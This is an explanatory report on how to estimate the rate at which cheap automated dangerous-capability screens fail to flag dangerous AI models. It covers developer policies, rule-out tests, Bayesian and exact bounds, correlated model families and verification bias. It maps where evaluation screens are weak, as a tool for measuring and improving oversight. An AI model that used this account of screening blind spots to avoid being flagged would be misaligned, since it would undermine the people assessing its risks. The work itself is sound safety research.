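# How often do cheap AI capability screens miss dangerous models? Estimating the false-negative rate from a few paired evaluations

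## Cheap screens, deep evaluations and what counts as a miss

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these evaluations before releasing a model and often during its development. The results affect how closely a company guards the model, who may use it and sometimes whether the company releases it.

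A computer can put several hundred questions to a model and grade the answers in an afternoon, while a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work can take months. Developers therefore run a *screen*, a cheap and mostly automated test, on many models and flag those that score above a cut-off for closer study. They reserve the *deep evaluation*, an expensive assessment that serves as the standard of comparison, for a few models. Examples are expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants. These trials usually measure *uplift*, which is how much more people achieve at a task with the model than people who have only other tools, such as web search.

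This division of labour is safe only if the screen rarely clears a dangerous model. The direct evidence comes from *paired evaluations*, each of which consists of a screen result and a deep-evaluation result for the same model in the same risk domain. Few models have both, and developers did not pick those few at random. Estimates from such data often have to be *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit the data under stated assumptions.

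### Two-stage testing in developers' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, separates the two stages most plainly, calling them "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a danger threshold. Deep dives provide further evidence on whether the scalable results are right, and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made this split because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

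Every model the policy covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a deep dive. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A model with low scores can therefore be released without any deep evaluation, and if the screen missed a dangerous capability, the test record would not show it. (Statisticians call it *verification bias* when the screen result influences which models receive a deep evaluation and so distorts the estimates.) OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", but the policy gives no number for recall, which is another word for sensitivity, defined below.

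In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further. Two weeks later, it was still applying the 2025 definition of a Critical cyber capability to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra had seen those flaws in its training data, so it also built a set of 20 more recent ones. Deeper, expert-led assessments then agreed with the benchmark screen. In them, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

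Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same idea differently. It uses an "alert threshold" that is meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. An alert leads to closer analysis, with outside experts where needed. If Google has already assessed a model, it may run only lightweight tests on a new version to confirm that it remains below the critical level.

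Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a preliminary assessment that compared a new model with the last model to have gone through comprehensive testing. The company would repeat the comprehensive testing if the new model was ahead on automated tests by a factor of four in "effective compute", a measure of training effort, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. If neither condition was met, it considered further testing unnecessary. With a relative screen like this, an error in the last comprehensive assessment carries over to every later model that stays below the threshold. The policy's successor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports.

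### Four outcomes and three rates

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 models have both a screen result and a deep result. Suppose also that the deep result is correct, although in practice it can be wrong, which makes the analysis considerably more complicated.

| | Deep evaluation: dangerous | Deep evaluation: not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the model | 2 hits | 2 false alarms | 4 |
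| Screen does not flag the model | 2 misses | 14 correct clearances | 16 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous models that the screen flags:

sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses) = 2/4 = 50%

The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is one minus sensitivity, the share of truly dangerous models that the screen fails to flag:

false-negative rate = misses / (hits + misses) = 2/4 = 50%

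The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged models that are in fact dangerous:

false omission rate = misses / (misses + correct clearances) = 2/16 = 12.5%

Both error rates have the same numerator, the two dangerous models that the screen cleared, but their denominators differ. The screen misses half of all dangerous models, yet seven in eight of the models it clears are harmless, so someone who looked only at those might think it works fairly well. This mistake is easy to make because the obvious way to audit a screen is to check a sample of the models it cleared. Such an audit estimates the false omission rate. To convert that into the miss rate, the auditor also needs to know how many dangerous models the screen flagged.

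The false omission rate depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. Write *p* for the share of models that are dangerous, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the share of harmless models that the screen flags. Then

false omission rate = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

In the table, *p* is 0.2, *m* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.125, so the false omission rate is 12.5%. If models improve until 12 of 20 are dangerous, and *m* and *f* stay the same, the screen misses 6 of the 12 and correctly clears 7 of the 8 harmless models. The false omission rate rises to 6/13, or 46%, while the miss rate stays at 50%. A reassuring audit of last year's cleared models can therefore go out of date even if the screen has not got worse.

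### What counts as one case

The table classifies each model as dangerous or not, which makes sense only for a particular kind of harm at a particular level of severity. In biology, OpenAI sets the High threshold at meaningful help for a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. The Critical threshold is much higher. A model meets it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. A screen for Critical capability is therefore correct if it doesn't flag a model that meets the High threshold but falls well short of the Critical one.

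*Elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, matters just as much. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, but it still treats any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a developer ran its screen on the public version of a model, which refuses many questions, and gave red-teamers a version that refuses none. A low screen score followed by an alarming deep result would look like a miss, but the refusals might explain the whole difference, and the screen's questions might be good.

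The unit of analysis is therefore one model, in one domain, at one danger threshold, with one level of elicitation. Testing one model in OpenAI's three tracked domains (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement) at two thresholds yields six cases, but they are related and carry less information than six separate models would. The trial's baseline also needs to match the threshold's. OpenAI defines its High biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, so a trial that compares the model with present-day web search could find a smaller gain than one that uses the 2021 baseline.

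### Moving the cut-off

A screen's miss rate depends on its cut-off. For a cut-off *c*, the miss rate is the probability that a truly dangerous model scores *c* or less, so it never falls as *c* rises. Suppose the four dangerous models in the invented example scored 82, 71, 58 and 44 out of 100, and the six highest-scoring harmless ones scored 75, 63, 55, 52, 47 and 41. The table above then corresponds to a cut-off of 60.

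| Cut-off | Models flagged | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 15.8% |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The models and questions are the same in every row. A published miss rate is almost meaningless without its cut-off, and so is a comparison of two screens whose makers chose their cut-offs with different degrees of caution. A screen can also achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging every model, but it then saves no deep evaluations.

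How developers set cut-offs affects this trade-off. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models trail the leaders, a model avoids the more thorough tests only if it scores below the cut-off on every one of several low-cost benchmarks. Because reaching the cut-off on any one benchmark triggers those tests, the rule catches at least as many dangerous models as each benchmark would alone, and produces at least as many false alarms. METR also advises setting the cut-off scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety". Google may update an alert threshold after an alert if closer study finds the model still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold is sensible if the old one was too low, but it cannot lower the miss rate for later models and may raise it.

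### The rule-out assumption

The usual reason for trusting a cheap test to clear a model is that it is easier than the real thing, so a model that fails it would also fail the harder test. In 2024 Anthropic applied this idea by defining "red-line" and "yellow-line" tests. A model that passes a red-line test needs the next tier of safeguards. A yellow-line test is easier to build or run, and its designers intend that any model that fails it would also fail the red-line test. One way to make a yellow-line test is to leave out an awkward step, such as registering a misspelt web domain in a test of whether a model can spread and sustain itself on its own. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic was to pause training and deployment until it had stronger protections in place or had new tests showing that the model was below the red line.

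(The word "pass" causes trouble here. A model passes a yellow-line test by solving the tasks, and gets flagged. In the everyday sense of passing a screening, as at an airport, it means going through unflagged.)

Anthropic used the same reasoning in its 2025 policy. To rule out two thresholds for automated AI research, the company considered it sufficient to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

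The assumption is that any model with the hard capability also has the easy one. If this were always true, the cell for misses in the two-by-two table would be empty and the false-negative rate would be zero. The false-negative rate therefore measures how often the assumption fails.

METR gives two conditions for treating failure on an easy task as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The task must be a prerequisite, meaning that an AI that could not do it very likely lacks the capability. The task must also be *robustly* beyond the model, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make, including fine-tuning on harmful tasks and using the best available tools.

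Either condition can fail. A model that is poor at designing a laboratory procedure from scratch might still guide a person through a published one, in which case the design task is not a prerequisite. Robustness is uncertain in an early test by the start-up FutureHouse, where models scored well below PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting biological protocols. Part of that gap may have arisen because the human participants could use tools and the models could not.

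Luca Righetti, a researcher who has written on AI and biological risk, remarked in 2024 that dangerous-capability tests are oddly one-directional, because a model that fails is probably safe but it is unclear whether one that passes is dangerous. OpenAI takes a similar view in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says that some evaluations can help rule out a capability threshold but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. As a result, people dispute high scores and run further tests, but they tend to accept low scores, even though misses can occur only among the low scores.

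Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. For one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, METR lists reference scores of 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 73.1% for the company's later reasoning model, o1-preview, and 79% for human experts. Once models score like experts, the test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, and developers need a harder one whose miss rate is again unknown.

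### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm in screening leads to an unnecessary deep evaluation, while a miss may put a dangerous model into public use without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it tracks only capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Correcting a miss after release is of limited use against such harms.

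In the invented example, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 prevents one miss and adds two false alarms, so it is worth doing whenever a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is actually hundreds or thousands of times as bad, a developer should accept many unnecessary deep evaluations to avoid one miss.

Policies extend this preference to cases where even thorough testing leaves doubt. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI did something similar with Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that preliminary results left the company unable to rule out a Critical cyber capability, and that it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.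 The formal finding that Astra had crossed the threshold came more than three weeks later.

False alarms are much easier to justify when a flag triggers only another test than when it triggers safeguards. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Monitoring a harmless model in the same way would waste that computing power, and users would also lose access to abilities that posed no danger.

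Treating a model as dangerous because its developer cannot rule the danger out can also reduce the evidence available. The developer then has less reason to find out whether the model is dangerous, and may never run the deep evaluation that would show whether the flag was a hit or a false alarm.

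## Statistical theory: what a handful of paired results can show

Suppose a developer has run both a screen and a deep evaluation on a few models and wants to know how often the screen misses dangerous ones. The calculation is simplest if the developer picked those models at random from all those it had screened and the deep evaluation is always right. In practice, developers choose models for a reason and deep evaluations are sometimes wrong, so the limits worked out here are a best case, and even these are very wide.

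### Only dangerous models count

With *p*, *m* and *f* as before (the share of models that are dangerous, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate), a random model is a hit with probability *p*(1 − *m*), a miss with probability *pm*, a false alarm with probability (1 − *p*)*f* and a correct clearance with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Multiplying these over all the pairs and collecting terms gives three separate factors:

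- one in *p*, which depends on how many models were dangerous and how many harmless
- (1 − *m*)^hits × *m*^misses
- one in *f*, which depends on the false alarms and correct clearances

The miss rate appears only in the middle factor, so harmless models carry no information about it. They do help estimate how common dangerous models are and how often the screen raises false alarms.

In the invented example of 20 pairs, 16 models were harmless, so the 50% miss rate was calculated from only the four dangerous ones. Even after a hundred deep evaluations, a developer that has never found a dangerous model has learned nothing about its screen's sensitivity. A long series of low screen scores followed by deep evaluations that found no danger is evidence of a low false omission rate, but a screen that never flagged anything would have produced the same record.

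### Exact limits on the miss rate

Suppose the deep evaluation has found *n* dangerous models. If the models are independent, a screen with miss rate *m* will flag all of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. A screen that misses one dangerous model in five has about an even chance of flagging three out of three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), so flagging all three is weak evidence that a screen is good.

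The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. Any higher miss rate would make the clean record less likely still.

| Dangerous models, all flagged | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/*n* | Pairs needed if one model in five is dangerous |
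|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% | about 5 |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | about 15 |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | about 25 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | about 50 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | about 295 |

The third column is the "rule of three", which many medical researchers use when a trial records no cases of a side effect. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to the exact limit in the second column. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples above 30. The rule gives 100% for three models, which excludes nothing, and an impossible 300% for one model, so the exact formula is the better choice for a handful of pairs.

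The same reasoning covers records that include misses. The upper limit is the miss rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of misses or fewer is 5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more is 5%. One miss among three dangerous models gives limits of 1.7% and 86%. The two misses among four in the invented example give limits of 10% and 90%, so the screen could be good or nearly useless.

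If the deep evaluation is right, a single miss shows that the miss rate is above zero, and so that the rule-out assumption fails for at least one model. No number of hits could prove that the miss rate is zero.

### Adding a prior

Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the miss rate before seeing the data. The standard choice for a rate is the beta distribution, with two parameters *a* and *b*. After *k* misses in *n* dangerous models, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) *posterior*, the updated distribution, with mean

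(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore works like earlier data, with *a* misses and *b* hits already on the books.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After zero misses in three models, the posterior is Beta(1, 4). Its mean is 1/5, or 20%, and its 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the general limit for zero misses in *n* models, 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). This equals the exact limit for *n* + 1 models, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra hit. For three models, the exact limit is 63%, and the extra hit lowers it to 53%.

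Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on miss rates near 0 and near 100%. The same three hits rule out rates near 100% and leave most of the weight near zero, so the mean falls to 0.5/4, or 12.5%. The table adds two priors that make stronger assumptions. Beta(2, 2) favours middling miss rates, while Beta(1, 9) favours low ones.

| Prior | Mean before any data | Mean after 0 misses in 3 | 95% upper limit after 0 in 3 | Mean after 0 misses in 59 |
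|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 12.5% | 44% | 0.8% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 20% | 53% | 1.6% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 29% | 58% | 3.2% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 7.7% | 22% | 1.4% |

With three models, the posterior mean ranges from 8% to 29%, depending on the prior. With 59 models, all four means are below 4%. The last prior gives the lowest limit with three models, 22%, but its limit was already 28% before the developer tested anything. Someone who reported only the 22% would be presenting a result that comes mostly from the prior as if it had been measured.

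Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in medical data. They tried symmetric priors, from the uniform prior to ones with nearly all their weight at 0 and 100%. After zero events in ten trials, the 95% upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24%. They concluded that such "noninformative" priors are not really noninformative when no events have been observed. They also objected that a symmetric prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a serious drug reaction. This objection is weaker for an AI screen, since a screen built on the wrong tasks could well miss most dangerous models.

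A forecast should use the posterior mean rather than an upper limit, because the mean is the probability that the screen misses the next dangerous model. After three hits, the chance of at least one miss among the next three dangerous models is 43% under the uniform prior and 28% under the Jeffreys prior.

Winkler and his co-authors warn against using the upper limit instead of the mean out of caution. Smith's newborn daughter had tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the posterior mean gave 5.3%, so the figure meant to be cautious made the disorder look less likely. A developer could make a similar mistake when replacing a screen. If it took the upper limit of 53% as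 the old screen's false-negative rate, a barely tested replacement would too easily look like an improvement.

### Where a defensible prior could come from

In another example from Winkler and colleagues, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A prior with that mean, and with a 95% chance that the new rate was below five times the old one, lowered the limit to 0.11%. This result depended mostly on the prior, which was defensible because it rested on long experience with a similar product.

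AI screens have no established miss rate to use as a prior. The nearest substitute is the same screen's record on earlier models or in another risk domain, which the analyst would have to discount. Suppose a screen flagged all ten dangerous models in another domain, and the analyst counts each as 0.3 of a hit. Adding these to a uniform prior on the miss rate gives Beta(1, 4). Three new hits change this to Beta(1, 7), which has a mean of 12.5% and an upper limit of 35%. The analyst must choose the discount of 0.3 by judgement, because there is no data from which to calculate it. Expert forecasts of deep results could also inform the prior, but their accuracy would need a separate check.

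A developer could also make dangerous models on purpose. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends using positive controls, which are reference models known to have a capability, to measure how often a test procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. However, a planted model may be easier to catch than a natural one. If its makers fine-tuned it on the material that the screen's questions cover, it will score well on them, whereas a model that became dangerous through general improvement might not.

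Engineers who certify safety-critical software have a method for priors that they can only partly justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that have evidence behind them, and then uses whichever compatible prior is least favourable to the claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic theorem, and it carries over if one treats a miss as a software failure. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a screen's miss rate is 5% or less, has no other belief about it, and wants to claim that it is at most 20%. The least favourable prior puts half its weight at exactly 5% and half just above 20%. After *n* hits and no misses, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

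0.95^*n* / (0.95^*n* + 0.8^*n*)

This rises from the assessor's initial 50% to 63% after three hits and 85% after ten, and it doesn't pass 95% until the 18th.

This caution requires far more data. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free runs it takes to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602. When they kept only a few of the uniform prior's probabilities and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to 46,861. Nobody will ever have that many paired evaluations, so any strong claim about a screen's miss rate will depend on the evidence behind the prior.

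### Related models count for less

The formulas so far treat dangerous models as independent. But a company often releases several models that share training data and design, and a later version may be an earlier one with further training. If a screen lacks questions on the skill that makes one of these models dangerous, it will probably miss the others too.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. For families of *s* models each, it is

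design effect = 1 + (*s* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the screen's results on two dangerous models from the same family. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the screen always flags both or misses both. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For six dangerous models in two families of three, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the six count as three. If the screen flagged them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 63%, where six independent models would have given 39%.

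Kaur points out that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5 and an average miss rate of *m*, the chance that a screen flags all three models in a family is (1 − *m*)(2 − *m*)(3 − *m*)/6. Squaring this for two families and setting the result to 5% gives *m* = 60%, close to the approximation's 63%.

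| Six dangerous models, all flagged | Effective number | Upper limit by the shortcut | Upper limit by the beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 39% | 39% |
| Two families of three, ρ = 0.5 | 3 | 63% | 60% |
| All six equally related, ρ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 83% | 80% |

The value of ρ is an assumption here. A record without any misses can't reveal whether misses cluster in families.

Grouping models into families by company may not be right either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Accurate models agreed more in their errors than weak ones, even when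 they came from different companies. This is a problem for screening because the most capable models are the ones that matter.

Later studies of other tasks also found correlated errors between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of around 0.65 between models' errors in estimating unknown quantities, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not detectably more correlated within model families than between them. These figures cannot be used as estimates of ρ, because they describe errors on individual questions, while a miss concerns a whole model. However, they make it risky to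 count models from three companies as three independent cases.

Dependence between test runs can also change what a long failure-free record shows. Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor starts with too little confidence in a program and doubts that its test runs are independent, further failure-free runs eventually *lower* the confidence the assessor can justify, because a long series of successes also fits a program whose results tend to repeat.

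### A thousand questions are still one model

Benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, but the sample size for a conclusion about models in general is the number of models tested. In the data of Kim and colleagues, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions, which makes almost a million answers, but for this purpose the sample size is still 71.

The same applies to a screen. If three dangerous models each answer 1,000 questions and the screen flags all three, the upper limit on its miss rate is 63%. It would still be 63% if each model answered 10,000 questions. Treating the 3,000 answers as 3,000 separate models would wrongly give a limit of 0.1%.

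Adding questions to a test reduces the misses that come from chance near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60% and a dangerous model would get 62% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 100 questions, it would score at or below the cut-off more than a third of the time. With 2,500 questions, this would happen about 2% of the time. More questions would not help catch a dangerous model that would score 45% on any number of them because they test the wrong skill.

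A stronger theory of benchmarks does not close this gap either. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks, but such a guarantee would still be about one model at a time.

### Three formal treatments of AI testing

Kaur asks how much a clean red-team result should change one's opinion of a model. Kaur computes how much more likely the clean result is if the model's rate of harmful output is acceptable than if it is high. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.57%. That is good evidence against a harm that would occur in 1% of responses, but very weak evidence against one that would occur in 0.01%. Kaur also counts a hundred probes from an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last reply, because the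 probes are not independent.

The limit of 0.57% applies to one model's outputs under one procedure. Kaur's more general formula comes closer to the miss rate. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure elicits harm from a high-risk model and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is high-risk by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

For a screen, 1 − *q*₁ is the miss rate *m* and *q*₀ is the false-alarm rate *f*, so a clearance multiplies the odds of danger by *m*/(1 − *f*). In the invented example this is 0.5/0.875 = 0.57, which takes the odds from 4 to 16 down to 2 to 14, as in the two-by-two table. The miss rate is an input to this formula, so it has to be estimated separately. If a developer knows only that the screen flagged three dangerous models out of three, *m* could be anything from 0 to 63%. With the same false-alarm rate, a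 clearance could then cut the odds of danger by anything from 28% to 100%. Kaur's positive controls would give *q*₁ for the reference models that someone had built and tested, and estimating a general miss rate would require many such models.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a negative finding as a statistical test. A developer sets a safety threshold for the rate at which a model succeeds at a dangerous task, runs independent trials, and checks whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. A sequential version of the test, which checks the evidence as it comes in, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The paper also corrects for testing several capabilities at once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and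 found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the associated policy claims.

If a model fails every attempt, the calculation is the same as for screens. We need 59 failed attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 5%, the same as the number of dangerous models a screen must flag, with no misses, for us to conclude that its miss rate is below 5%. The attempts are cheap, but finding 59 dangerous models would require deep evaluations of several hundred models at the prevalence assumed earlier.

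Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, do describe misses at the level of models. They place danger on a scale and posit a "test sensitivity" function *r*(*y*), the rate at which a set of tests detects danger at level *y*. For a model whose true level is above the threshold, the chance that the tests fail to show the crossing is

exp(−area under *r* between the threshold and the model's level)

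If *r* is 0.5 throughout and the threshold is 5, the tests miss a model at level 6 with probability 61% and a model at level 10 with probability 8%. A screen's miss rate is therefore an average over the dangerous models that exist, and those just past the threshold are the easiest to miss. In one of the paper's scenarios, the developer has few tests for severe dangers, so *r* drops to 0.1 above level 6, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to 40%.

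Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration. They considered METR's tests of software and research work and Apollo Research's tests for deceptive scheming, and concluded that it would be hard to infer *r* from either. Estimating *r* would require screen results for dangerous models at several distances above the threshold, and hence more paired evaluations than estimating a single miss rate.

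## Statistical theory: when models that pass the screen are rarely checked

If a developer runs deep evaluations mainly on flagged models, nearly all the dangerous models it finds will be flagged ones, even if the screen is poor. Sensitivity calculated from the checked models alone will therefore be too high. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and their corrections, bounds and study designs also apply to AI screens. However, a developer with 20 models can learn much less from them than a hospital with 5,000 patients.

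### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors rarely order an invasive test for someone who seems healthy. Many prostate cancer screening programmes measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. A man with a low PSA level usually has no biopsy, so nobody learns whether he has cancer. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein described the resulting error as work-up bias. In 1983, Begg and Greenes called it verification bias and published what became the standard correction.

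*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors then verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, and find two missed cases. Among the people verified, the test caught 80 of 82 cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%. The calculation leaves out the other 18 missed cases because they were never verified. The bias also lowers the share of healthy people the test appears to clear correctly, from 90% to 47%.

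The false omission rate among the 83 verified negatives is 2.4% (two had the disease), the same as among all 830 negatives. The correction depends on these two rates being equal.

Researchers often overlooked the bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

One large trial largely avoided it for PSA by recommending a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis after seven years, whatever his PSA level. About two-thirds of the men analysed had at least one biopsy. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, report that a cut-off of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, close to the trial's own trigger for an earlier biopsy, caught only 20.5% of the cancers. Their figures imply that about 19% of the men below the cut-off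 had cancer. The test therefore had a false omission rate of 19% and a miss rate of almost 80%. (Most of these cancers were low-grade, and PSA was better at picking out the aggressive ones.)

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Another invented example also has 20 models and a deep evaluation that is always right. The screen flags eight models, and the developer checks all eight plus two of the 12 unflagged models.

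| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Unflagged | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

All four models known to be dangerous were flagged, so the naive sensitivity is 100%.

Begg and Greenes start from Bayes' rule, which expresses sensitivity in terms of quantities that selective checking need not distort:

P(flagged | dangerous) = P(dangerous | flagged) P(flagged) / [P(dangerous | flagged) P(flagged) + P(dangerous | unflagged) P(unflagged)]

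The developer knows P(flagged) and P(unflagged) because it screened every model. It estimates the other two probabilities from the checked models in each group. Multiplying through by the number of models gives

corrected sensitivity = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the number of flagged models times the share of checked flagged models that are dangerous, and *B* is the same product for unflagged models. In Alonzo's example, *A* is 170 × 80/170 = 80 and *B* is 830 × 2/83 = 20, which recovers the true sensitivity of 80%.

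The correction can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. The naive sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The correction estimates 66.7 cancers among all patients with abnormal scans (*A*) and 50 among all those with normal scans (*B*), which lowers the sensitivity to 57%. Alonzo reports a larger drop in a real study of 487 patients with chest pain, where the sensitivity of a heart scan fell from 74% to 24%.

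In the example of 20 models, the correction leaves the estimated sensitivity at 100%, because *A* is 8 × 4/8 = 4 and *B* is 12 × 0/2 = 0. If one of the two checked unflagged models had been dangerous, *B* would have been 6 and the corrected sensitivity 40%, so the result of a single deep evaluation would have changed the estimate by 60 percentage points.

### Why the correction fails when it finds few misses

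Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in much larger samples. In their cancer example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if the 40 biopsies include five missed cases, 77% if they include two, 87% if they include one and 100% if they include none. Chance alone could easily produce two missed cases instead of five.

Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test by the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random person without it, and set the true value at 0.75. When only 10% of people received the definitive test, mostly those with high scores, the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. The estimates were close to correct on average, but any single study could be far off. They estimated that a study of 100 patients who all received the definitive test would be equally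 precise.

The total number of checks mattered less than how they were spread across the scores. In one version of the simulation, 60% of people received the definitive test, but almost none of those with low scores did, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. In another version, only 10% received it, but the checks were spread fairly evenly over the scores, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. For an AI developer, a few extra deep evaluations of unflagged models can therefore be more useful than many extra evaluations of flagged ones.

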